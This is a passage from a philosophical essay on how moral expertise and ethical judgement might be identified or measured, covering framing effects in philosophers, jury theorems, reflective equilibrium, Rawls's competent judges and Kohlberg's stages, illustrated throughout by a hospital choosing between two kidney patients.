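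Hoffmann's conclusion is convincing if the aim is to pick out the best judge, but it is too strong if it means that the criteria are useless, because some of them can rule people out. Even without a moral theory, the hospital can see that it should not ask Ruth's brother who ought to get the kidney.

### Judging advisers by what happens to the people they advise

One reply to McGrath is that moral advice can be checked independently, by looking at how life goes for the people who take it. Suppose a man has not spoken to his sister for years, and an adviser tells him to apologise for something he did. He apologises, and within months they are close again, though nothing else important in his life has changed. This is some evidence that the advice was right. If the same happens to most people the adviser counsels, the best explanation may be that the adviser has moral knowledge. An outsider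 needs only elementary moral judgement to see that the man's life has improved, so the outsider could still learn something from an expert.

This check might work well for advice about families and friendships, where most people agree on what an improvement looks like. It works badly when doing the right thing leaves the person advised worse off. A nurse who follows good advice to report a dangerous surgeon may lose her job and her friends at work. Our doctor's career may flourish if she follows advice to please the director. An outsider would have to correct for this by counting the effects on everybody else and weighing them against each other, which is no longer elementary. A person with practical wisdom might manage it, but the hospital would first need a way to identify such a person.

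Outcome bias makes the check even less reliable, because good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance and people will rate the adviser lower for it. The kidney decision shows the check's limits most clearly, since following advice to choose Ruth would improve Ruth's life and make Daniel's worse, and the opposite advice would reverse this.

### Our better-prepared selves

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, starts instead with a kind of moral superior that most people already accept, their own later selves. Someone deciding whether to become a vegetarian, for example, may spend weeks gathering facts, comparing similar cases, checking her own thinking for self-interest and talking to people she respects. She does this because she expects her later self to judge better than she does now. Otherwise the preparation would be pointless. Afterwards she can often say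 what she had missed.

Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have the same kind of advantage over the average person that this later self has over the earlier one. They have more time for moral questions, as well as training in logic, a clearer grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the literature and colleagues who criticize their mistakes. If preparation makes a person more reliable about one question, these advantages should make philosophers more reliable about moral questions generally.

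The argument is plausible for errors that preparation can fix, such as ignorance of how farms work or a failure to notice one's own self-interest. It is much less clear whether preparation removes deeper errors. Aristotle had time, logical skill, clear concepts and excellent colleagues, and he still thought that capturing slaves could be just. Lohmar considers whether bias cancels out philosophers' advantages, and thinks they are unlikely to have a special bias strong enough to do so. But Aristotle's neighbours made the same error he did. He may have been more reliable than they were on other questions, but his judgment would not have helped them on that one.

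Lohmar also acknowledges that being better than average is not enough if the average is very poor. Someone who is right about yes/no questions 45% of the time does better than someone who is right 30% of the time, but would do better still by tossing a coin. He assumes that ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance. That is probably true of moral questions overall, most of which are easy, but it is less obvious for the hard cases in which people look for an expert.

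### Credentials for reasoning

A more modest approach is to test how people reason and leave open whether their conclusions are right. Bina and colleagues describe six capacities that the philosophers Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2019 for a reliable moral judge: logical competence, conceptual understanding, empirical competence, openness to revising one's opinions, empathic understanding, and avoidance of bias.

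An examiner could test several of these without knowing the right answer to any hard case. One of Schaefer and Savulescu's examples is a voter who thinks that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that her favourite should not be punished. She has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and anyone can see this without deciding which. A hospital could usefully test its doctors in a similar way.

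The drawback is that the hospital can no longer learn what it wanted to know from the credential. Bina and colleagues note that such an account cannot explain the experts' superiority by their knowledge unless it includes the claim that they reach moral knowledge. The doctor who chooses Ruth and the doctor who chooses Daniel could both get full marks. A consistent, well-informed and imaginative racist might do well on most of the list, and an examiner who failed him for bias would be relying on a moral judgement that race should not count.

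Still, the ability to avoid bias is the easiest to test, at least for influences such as word order that nobody defends. Philosophers should do well, since other research suggests that they reason better than most people. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that philosophers did better on a reasoning test. One well-known question on it asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

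### Order and framing effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They varied the order in which participants saw trolley problems, cases of moral luck, and pairs of cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree.

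The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than to kill him as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel reported in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that either 62% or 46% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine, depending on the order in which they had read the cases. If this result is right, some philosophers were using their skill to find principles that fitted judgements influenced by the order of the cases.

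In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, using famous cases that most philosophers would recognise. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

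Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Participants who first read about switching the runaway boxcar onto the side track rated switching 3.2 on average. Participants who had just read about someone pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path rated it 4.2, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of pushing shifted by only 0.18 standard deviations. The philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups.

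The philosophers did no better with the disease problem and a similar case about a nuclear accident. Of the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the wording described how many people would die, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. If one of the programmes is better and the wording makes no moral difference, at least 23% of the philosophers' choices and at least 20% of the other participants' choices were wrong.

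Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer the objection that people read "200" as "at least 200". If that were the reason, the same wording should have had the same effect in the second case. Instead, people who had just read the opposite wording moved closer to an even split. They add that experts should have been more likely to know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

Neither reflection nor specialisation reduced the order effects. People told to reflect spent roughly twice as long on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one instead of 49, but the order effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as morally equal if they read the switch case first, and 56% did if they read it second. For the other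 philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so it should not count as evidence that studying ethics makes people less steady.

The later study did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of cases changes which principles philosophers endorse. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate whichever case came first (59% and 62%). Too few of them were in conditions like the original ones for a proper comparison, but the claim that order changes philosophers' principles now has much less support than the claim that it changes their judgements of cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, a website for philosophers, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects.

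Other irrelevant factors also influence philosophers. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich found in 2013 that philosophers' moral judgements depended on whether they were asked to imagine themselves or someone else acting in the story. The effect was about as large as in other people, but in the opposite direction. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz reported in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) that personality was related to judgements even among people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate.

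These experiments give strong reason not to choose philosophers for the consistency of their first reactions. They are weaker evidence against Lohmar's view, because spending a minute and a half on a trolley problem is very different from spending months reading and arguing. A philosopher might be as easily swayed as anyone by the order of two files and still be better at noticing that the hospital never considers people with severe learning disabilities for transplants. Nobody has measured whether philosophers are better at noticing such omissions.

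Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce such biases, as might changing how choices are presented. Feedback could teach a doctor to give the same answer whichever file she opens first, since she can see when her answer changes, but it could not teach her whether Ruth is the right choice. Instead of training its doctors, the hospital could give half of its transplant committee Ruth's file first and the other half Daniel's.

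## Whether agreement or reflection can replace a known right answer

A hospital that cannot identify its best moral judge might let several doctors vote, or ask one doctor to think until her views fit together. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer in advance. How well they work depends on how good the doctors' judgement already is and on whether the doctors make the same mistakes.

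### When a majority does better than its members

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result about majorities in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, so learning that one person is right tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

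P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* people are right. If *p* is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, P falls towards zero.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (31%), four (36%) or five (17%) of them are right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single judge. With 25 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

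The theorem does not help the hospital find out which kind of judges it has. Suppose all five doctors vote for Ruth. If each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right about 99% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the same verdict is right only about 12% of the time. The hospital sees the same five votes in either case. People are probably right more often than not about moral questions in general, since most are easy, but nobody has shown this for cases like Ruth and Daniel's.

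The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021), this doesn't require moral realism. A constructivist can accept it too, as long as whatever settles the right answer was in place before people voted.

### Why a large majority can be wrong together

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. A secret ballot stops the doctors from copying each other, but their errors can still have a common cause, such as a misleading file they all read or teachers they shared.

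Suppose five doctors learned their ethics in the same training programme. Its outlook suits 80% of cases, and in those each doctor has an 80% chance of being right. In the rest, each has a 30% chance. Each doctor is right 70% of the time overall. If they judged independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time and a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 1% of the time. Because they share an outlook, those figures are 79% and about 11%. Even with a thousand doctors from the programme, the majority would be right only about 80% of the time, and when the outlook misled them, about 700 would vote for the wrong patient.

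A shared interest also makes agreement weaker evidence. If the director wants Daniel to get the kidney and decides on all five doctors' promotions, five votes for Daniel may be little better evidence than one. The same would have been true of a parliament of slave owners voting on slavery. Tests that score a machine's answers against the majority's need the same caution.

The encyclopedia entry explains why trying to restore independence by looking only at doctors with the same training and evidence usually fails. Their remaining differences may be independent, but for some kinds of training and evidence, most people will be wrong more often than right, so the assumption that *p* is above one half no longer holds. Taking more common causes into account makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

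The hospital could instead rely on one very good doctor. A doctor who is right 90% of the time does better than a majority vote of five who are each right 70% of the time, even if the five judge independently. But the hospital would have to identify her, which raises the credentials problem again. The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point in defending democracy against rule by the competent. Even if some citizens judge better than others, he argues, nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt.

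### How far people agree about dilemmas

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used the Moral Machine, a popular website, to ask about the switch, footbridge and loop versions of the trolley problem. In the loop case, a man can divert the trolley onto a side track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five people.

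Averaged across countries, 81% of people chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study by Bago and colleagues, in which people in all 45 countries favoured sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

People who agree that pushing is worse than switching can still disagree about whether to push. If each question has one right answer for everybody, at least 49% of the answers to the footbridge case and 19% of the answers to the switch case were wrong, with each country weighted equally.

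Countries also differed in how willing people were to sacrifice someone. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) summarizes the research as finding less acceptance in Eastern countries than in Western ones. Awad and colleagues found this too, but they warn that comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the gap, because Americans were among the most willing in the West and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East.

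Part of the variation may come from social pressure. People were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three trolley cases. Earlier research, all in Western societies, found that people who endorse such sacrifices are seen as less trustworthy. Awad and colleagues suggest that this reputation does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some people within a country agree because they could lose friends by disagreeing, and their agreement is not evidence that their answer is correct.

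The participants were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Research in smaller communities has had mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour sacrificing some people to save more, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua.

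Awad and colleagues think the shared order of the three cases probably comes from basic processes in the human mind, although *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they have no supporting evidence. If Awad and colleagues are right, the 42 countries do not provide 42 independent pieces of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Peter Singer. People have been able to kill by pushing for as long as humans have existed, but they have been able to divert a trolley for only a century or two. Singer thinks evolution gave people a strong emotional reaction to the older way of killing, and that how long a way of killing has existed has no moral importance. Someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's body as a means can reply that the reaction picks out a real moral difference.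 Both of them would expect agreement across the 42 countries.

### How far people agree about cooperation

People agree more about general norms than about dilemmas. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral attitudes to seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. They report that every moral attitude they found was positive, and that attitudes to most of the seven appeared in most societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, analysed accounts of 256 societies by computer and again found attitudes to most of the seven in most societies.

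The 60 societies included one apparent exception, a type of stealing that people seemed to approve of. In the blog post *Universals of Morality (without God)*, Godfrey (2024) quotes Whitehouse's explanation that the thief was boldly asserting dominance, so people were putting bravery above respect for property. This may be true, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, because a researcher can usually find one of the seven values that explains an exception. Curry and colleagues also allow that people will condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

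These accounts are imperfect evidence. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and punishment in 15 cultures, warns that databases built from such accounts have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated categories. But there is other evidence of agreement on milder questions. Curry and colleagues also list an older study, with samples from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, that found general consensus on how far various antisocial acts should be tolerated.

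Even perfect agreement on these norms would leave many ethical decisions open. Two doctors can agree that scarce resources should be divided fairly and still choose different patients. A society can respect property rights and still treat some people as property. Some of the shared values also don't look like moral knowledge. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity and cite data in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it, but many people today would say those cultures were wrong.

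### When informed people disagree

Suppose two doctors have read the same files, have the same medical knowledge and judge equally well in easy cases. One chooses Ruth and the other Daniel, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how confident each doctor should remain.

David Christensen and Adam Elga have defended the conciliatory view, on which two doctors who disagree should each move a long way towards the other's opinion. If both are right 80% of the time and err independently, then when they disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is equally likely to be right, so each should become only 50% confident in their own answer. If the first doctor has good reason to think that she is right 80% of the time and her colleague 70%, she should be 63% confident.

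Thomas Kelly has defended a version of the steadfast view, on which a doctor may keep her confidence if the reasons really do support her. If Ruth's years of waiting do give her the stronger claim, and the first doctor has seen this, a colleague's mistake does not weaken the first doctor's reasons. But the colleague can say the same about Daniel, and neither doctor can tell from their own reasoning which of them is mistaken.

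One objection to the conciliatory view is that it might have required reformers, such as early opponents of slavery, to give up their opinion because most of their educated neighbours rejected it. A conciliatory philosopher can answer that the neighbours profited from slavery, which gave the reformers an independent reason to trust them less. This answer works when one side has an obvious interest or has its facts wrong, but not when two careful doctors with nothing to gain disagree.

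Much depends on who counts as an equally reliable judge. Elga argues that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds to think the other less reliable and can stay confident. But each is judging the other's reliability by her own moral views, which is not an independent check. McGrath concludes that if a person has no more reason to think her opponent is mistaken than to think she is mistaken herself, her belief on the disputed question is not knowledge.

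This conclusion seems right for the kidney decision. It limits what either doctor can claim to know, but it doesn't settle which patient should get the kidney, and the doctors still have to choose by tomorrow.

### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to use agreement without trusting everybody's opinion. He begins by choosing judges. A competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence, but she must have ordinary knowledge of the world and know the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She must also be able to imagine the interests of everyone involved and weigh each as carefully as if it were her own.

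None of these marks refers to what she decides. Rawls wants to support moral principles by showing that they fit the verdicts of competent judges. If he had defined competent judges as people who accept those principles, his argument would have been circular. He adds that ideologies have a different flaw, because they restrict competence to members of a particular race, class or institution, and such membership has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

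Rawls then selects the verdicts that meet certain conditions, which he calls considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from her verdict, and must have studied the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The conflict must be real, and preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind. She must feel certain of her verdict, and competent judges at other times and places must have reached the same one in similar cases. She must also not have reached it by deliberately applying an ethical principle, because a verdict that comes from a principle can't be used to test that principle.

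The doctor's choice between Ruth and Daniel fails several of these conditions. The case is hard, the director may punish her for her answer, and other competent doctors disagree with her. Rawls thinks it is unreasonable to be confident in a judgement when competent people disagree about it. His conditions also exclude every verdict on a trolley problem, because the cases are invented.

The next step is to find principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts as the judges. Rawls tests such principles in four ways:

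1. They should fit the considered judgements.
2. Competent judges should come to accept them after free discussion.
3. They should settle existing disputes and new, difficult cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
4. When a principle conflicts with some of the judgements, people should sometimes conclude that the judgements were mistaken.

As an example of the last test, Rawls says people often blame others for character traits that those people could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points this out, many withdraw the blame and keep the principle that forbids it.

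Like the partial calibration that Irikefe recommends, the procedure starts with easy cases and extends trust to hard ones. It also adds principles, which the doctor can apply to Ruth and Daniel and can use to overturn a familiar judgement. Rawls's marks of competence include intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness, which help people find the truth in other fields. He assumes that similar qualities help in ethics, but nobody can confirm this by counting how often competent judges are right.

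Shared errors are also difficult to keep out. A Greek slave owner might have changed his mind about slavery if he had weighed a slave's interests as if they were his own, so a strict examiner would not call most slave owners competent. But an examiner from the same city might have thought the owners already gave slaves' interests due weight, and requiring agreement would then have favoured the common view.

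When two claims are equal and cannot both be met, Rawls recommends a fair but arbitrary method, such as drawing the highest card. This does not quite fit a doctor who thinks one patient has the stronger claim but cannot tell which. Still, if she is 50% confident in each answer, drawing a card gives her the same chance of being right as following her own preference.

### Fitting principles and cases to each other

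Rawls later developed the fourth test into a fuller method, which he named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her judgements and principles agree.

Suppose the doctor starts with the principle that a kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life. She then thinks of a woman who has waited eight years and would gain 14 years of life, and a man who joined the list yesterday and would gain 14 years and one month. Under her principle, the man would get the kidney, but she is sure that would be unfair. So she changes the principle to go by years of life only when the difference is large, and by waiting time otherwise.

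Next she remembers thinking that a prisoner should go to the bottom of the list, which her new principle doesn't support. She looks for a relevant difference between the prisoner and the other patients, and finds only that she dislikes what he did. This time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

When she returns to Ruth and Daniel, the principle favours Daniel, who would gain about twice as many years. She could accept this, or amend the principle again so that five years on dialysis outweigh the difference. Either choice would bring her views into agreement, and the method does not determine which she should make.

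Rawls prefers wide reflective equilibrium to the narrow kind, in which people mostly tidy up the judgements they started with. In the wide kind, the doctor also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from psychology and other sciences. She might ask which rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would need a kidney at 29 or at 61. Rawls accepts that nobody could consider every relevant argument, but people can get closer to the ideal by comparing their view with a few serious alternatives.

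### Coherent mistakes and different destinations

The oldest worry about the method is that a person who begins with bad judgements may only make them more consistent. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had shown why a person's confidence in a moral belief should make it credible. A set of beliefs could be coherent and still be false. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing people at random.

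Defenders answer that the wide version requires her to expose this belief to every relevant argument and allows any part of her view to change. If she still believes it afterwards, they say, she is like a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure can't help her. The comparison is fair, but other scientists can point to fossils, whereas people who disagree with her about killing can offer only further moral judgements and arguments, which she may not accept.

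The method can still remove some errors. For example, a slave owner might reject slavery after applying the principle of treating like cases alike to himself and his slaves. But he might instead invent a relevant difference between himself and them, as many defenders of slavery did.

Different people may also reach different views, even when all of them follow the method well. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Getting the community to converge on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult, even with many constraints on how members deliberated. The model doesn't measure how often this happens among real people, but it shows that people can each hold views that fit together and still disagree with one another.

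The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that reaching equilibrium does not automatically justify a careful person's conclusions. When two people reach different conclusions, they should look for where their reasoning diverged. One may have started from a different judgement or never considered a principle the other found convincing. If they find no mistake, Scanlon thinks they can conclude that both views are equally justified, which need not mean that there is no objective answer.

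That defends the method as a way to justify beliefs. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise describes it as an account of justification rather than truth. Scoring ethical judgements requires more than justification, because conflicting answers to a question cannot both be correct, even if they are equally justified. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, goes further and argues that the method cannot do what people want a moral method to do. This seems too strong if the aim is to expose conflicts in a person's views, since the doctor did find one in her view of the prisoner.

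### Whether deliberation improves judgement

Testing whether thinking harder improves moral judgement requires a measure of improvement that does not assume the right answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment provides one, since better judgement should at least be less influenced by the order of the cases. Making people pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of a case, or other ways of describing it, did not reduce that influence, even among philosophers. The encyclopedia cites this result against reflective equilibrium, because the judgements people start with may depend on things they themselves consider irrelevant.

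Defenders reply that people can take such findings into account when they reflect. A doctor who knows about order effects can read the two files again in the opposite order. This is a good answer for influences that researchers have already discovered. But the experiment is still evidence that telling people to reflect briefly is not enough.

Group deliberation also makes people's errors more alike, because they share information and arguments. Suppose five doctors, whose errors are independent, are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 84% of the time. After a long discussion, each is right 80% of the time, but they always agree, so the majority is right only 80% of the time, less often than before. If they had improved just as much and kept their errors independent, the majority would have been right 94% of the time.

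Nobody can measure these percentages for the kidney decision, but the hospital can ask each doctor to write down a verdict and reasons before the meeting and again afterwards. If three of them switch to Daniel, the notes may show whether they learned something about his prognosis or only heard what the director wanted.

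## Why judging an ethical decision takes wisdom, and attempts to measure it

Somebody has to read the doctors' notes and decide whether the three who switched to Daniel learned something or gave in to the director. A reader who doesn't see what matters in the case will misread the notes too. Seeing what matters is part of practical wisdom. Aristotle's account of practical wisdom helps explain why ethical decisions are hard to assess, and why psychologists have the same difficulty when they try to measure wisdom.

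### Where the rules run out

Aristotle thought a virtuous person avoids two extremes. A courageous person, for example, is neither cowardly nor reckless, but feels as much fear as the danger warrants. Nobody can find the right amount by arithmetic. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, that doesn't mean he should eat six.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* entry, Aristotle denied that any set of rules, however complicated, could settle every practical question, because circumstances vary too much. He thought the same was true of medicine and navigation. But he held that some rules have no exceptions, such as those against murder, theft and adultery.

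Hospital rules have similar limits. A ban on selling organs settles some cases completely, and a points system settles many more. But suppose Daniel missed four clinic appointments. The hospital takes points off for these, because a patient who misses appointments may also fail to take the drugs that protect a new kidney. On another page of his file, a nurse noted that Daniel's mother was dying when he missed them. The hospital could add an exception for bereavement, but the next patient may have missed his appointments because his bus route closed.

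A practically wise doctor would notice that all four dates fall in one month and look for the reason. According to the encyclopedia, this insight isn't mysterious, and she could put it into words. She could explain that missed appointments matter only as evidence of how Daniel would look after a kidney, and that these four are poor evidence.

She also needs decent aims. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the skill of achieving whatever one wants. A clever doctor who wanted to please the director might use the nurse's note to defend Daniel but keep quiet about a similar note in Ruth's file.

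Aristotle defined the right choice as the one that reason determines, as a practically wise person would determine it. This could mean that her choosing something makes it right, or that she is good at recognizing what is right independently of her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the second reading, on which other people should treat her views as authoritative because she reasons so well. On either reading, a hospital judging a doctor's choice has to ask what a wise person would have chosen, which doesn't help if the hospital can't tell who is wise.

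Aristotle was aware of the problem. He compared someone with only this definition to a medical student who knows nothing about medicines except that the right ones are those an expert would prescribe. According to the encyclopedia, he never explicitly says he has found the missing standard. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he begins his discussion of practical wisdom by considering "who are the persons we credit with it". That is a natural place to start, but it relies on people crediting the right persons.

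### The regress of assessors

Suppose the doctor never read the nurse's note and passed over Daniel partly because of the missed appointments. The hospital asks a colleague to review her decision. If the colleague also thinks missed appointments need no explanation, he will find her reasoning complete. He could fault her for overlooking the note only if he saw that it mattered.

Suppose ten features of the case matter, and the doctor noticed seven. A reviewer who sees all ten will give her seven out of ten, but a reviewer who sees only the same seven will give her full marks. If a better doctor takes account of all ten, the second reviewer may think three of them are distractions and rate her below the doctor who missed them.

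This leads to a regress:

1. To tell reliably whether someone decided a hard case well, an assessor has to see which features matter and how much, which takes practical wisdom.
2. So a hospital that relies on an assessor needs some reason to think that she has practical wisdom.
3. The main evidence that she has it is that she handles hard cases well.
4. To judge that evidence reliably, whoever chooses her needs practical wisdom too, and so does whoever chooses that person.

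The chain of assessors must go on forever, loop back to someone already in it, or stop at someone whose wisdom nobody has checked. The puzzle in the *Charmides* and the credentials problem are about outsiders who lack an expert's knowledge. The regress affects experts too, since a committee of wise people would have the same difficulty proving that they were wise.

The regress is about what people can know, so it doesn't show that the doctor is unwise. It also arises outside ethics, for example in checking eyesight. How serious it is depends on how much checking people can do without already being wise.

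### Ways out of the regress

People can often recognise a good reason they could not have found themselves, as the colleague probably would if the nurse showed him her note. So an assessor may need less wisdom than the first step implies.

This is also why a group can gain more from discussion than from voting. Suppose each of five people independently notices 30% of the features that matter, but everyone recognises a feature once somebody mentions it. Together they would notice about 83% of the features (1 − 0.7⁵). If they voted on a yes/no question instead, and each had a 30% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 16% of the time.

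The 83% depends on people noticing different things. If none of the five thinks about patients who never reach the waiting list, discussion won't help. People may also accept a bad reason when someone presents it well, and they may recognise that a reason matters without knowing how much weight to give it.

Most people can also spot gross errors. They don't need practical wisdom to see that a doctor has mixed up two files or sold a kidney, so a hospital can exclude the worst assessors without a wise person's help. But nearly all candidates will pass this test, and the hospital will not know which of them is wisest. Which errors seem gross depends on the society, since most of a Greek slave owner's neighbours would have seen nothing wrong with owning slaves.

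Testing assessors on easy cases helps identify those who judge hard cases well only if people who are bad at hard cases are also somewhat worse at easy ones. Suppose half the candidate assessors are wise, and each candidate judges 20 easy cases. If wise candidates get each case right 98% of the time and the others 90% of the time, a candidate with a perfect score has an 85% chance of being wise. If both groups get 98% right, a perfect score leaves the chance at 50%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, because finding out would require a way to score the hard cases.

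People with a little wisdom may also be able to use it to get more. Engineers do something similar when they make a flat metal plate without a flat plate to copy. They work three plates against each other in pairs, turning them and removing the high spots. Two plates can fit together perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates that all fit each other in every position have to be flat. Judges can also compare and correct their views, but three people who agree may all be wrong in the same way.

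People can still correct the faults they recognise. A doctor who knows that she favours patients who remind her of relatives can watch for this, and may notice other biases in the process. But she needs decent aims already, or practice may make her more clever without improving her ethical decisions.

*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with 555 Canadian and American adults, some of whom kept diaries about their experiences in the third person, as if writing about somebody else. According to Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, this kind of training improved people's reasoning about conflicts more than first-person reflection did. The training raised scores on a measure of wise reasoning, which shows a gain in wisdom only if the measure is a good one.

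### Kohlberg's stages

Starting in the 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to measure moral reasoning without marking people's verdicts right or wrong. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A chemist sells a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. An interviewer asks people whether Heinz should steal the drug and keeps asking them why.

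Trained raters assign the reasons to stages by comparing them with examples in a long manual. At the first stage, people think about obedience and punishment, and at the second, about their own interests and fair exchange. At the third, they think about being a good person in the eyes of those close to them, and at the fourth, about maintaining law and social order. At the fifth, they appeal to rights and a social contract, and at the sixth, to universal principles. Two people can score at the same stage even if one says Heinz should steal and the other says he should not.

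In 1983, Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported that two raters' scores on one form of the interview agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98. They had followed a group of boys from the Chicago area for 20 years, and found that the boys mostly moved up through the stages in order. The highest stage was so rare that the final manual left it out. Augusto Blasi found that scores were related to conduct in most of the studies he reviewed in 1980, though the strength of the relation varied with the type of behaviour.

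The raters' agreement shows that they applied the manual the same way, not that reasoning about rights is better than reasoning about loyalty. Kohlberg argued for that ranking separately, drawing on Kant and Rawls, so his scores depend on a moral theory that many philosophers reject.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that his scheme undervalued reasoning about care and relationships, which she thought was more common among women. Later reviews found little difference between men's and women's scores. This is evidence against the test being biased against women, but it doesn't show that care deserves a lower stage than rights. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries and found that the highest stages were missing from traditional village societies. Those scores could mean that villagers reason less well about ethics, or that the scoring manual favors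 the way educated city-dwellers talk.

### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest, another American psychologist, replaced the interview with a questionnaire in the 1970s. In his Defining Issues Test, people read several dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 considerations. They rate how important each one is and rank the top four, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The traditional score is the percentage of all points that go to considerations from Kohlberg's highest stages. With six dilemmas there are 60 points, so someone who gives 27 of them to such considerations scores 45.

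No rater has to interpret anything, so agreement between raters isn't an issue. Some of the considerations are meaningless but sound impressive, to catch people who pick whatever sounds sophisticated.

Scores rise with education, and doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science were among the highest scorers in Rest's research. He and his colleagues found modest links between scores and conduct. The philosophy students' high scores are a reason not to expect too much from those links, since ethics professors do not behave clearly better than other professors.

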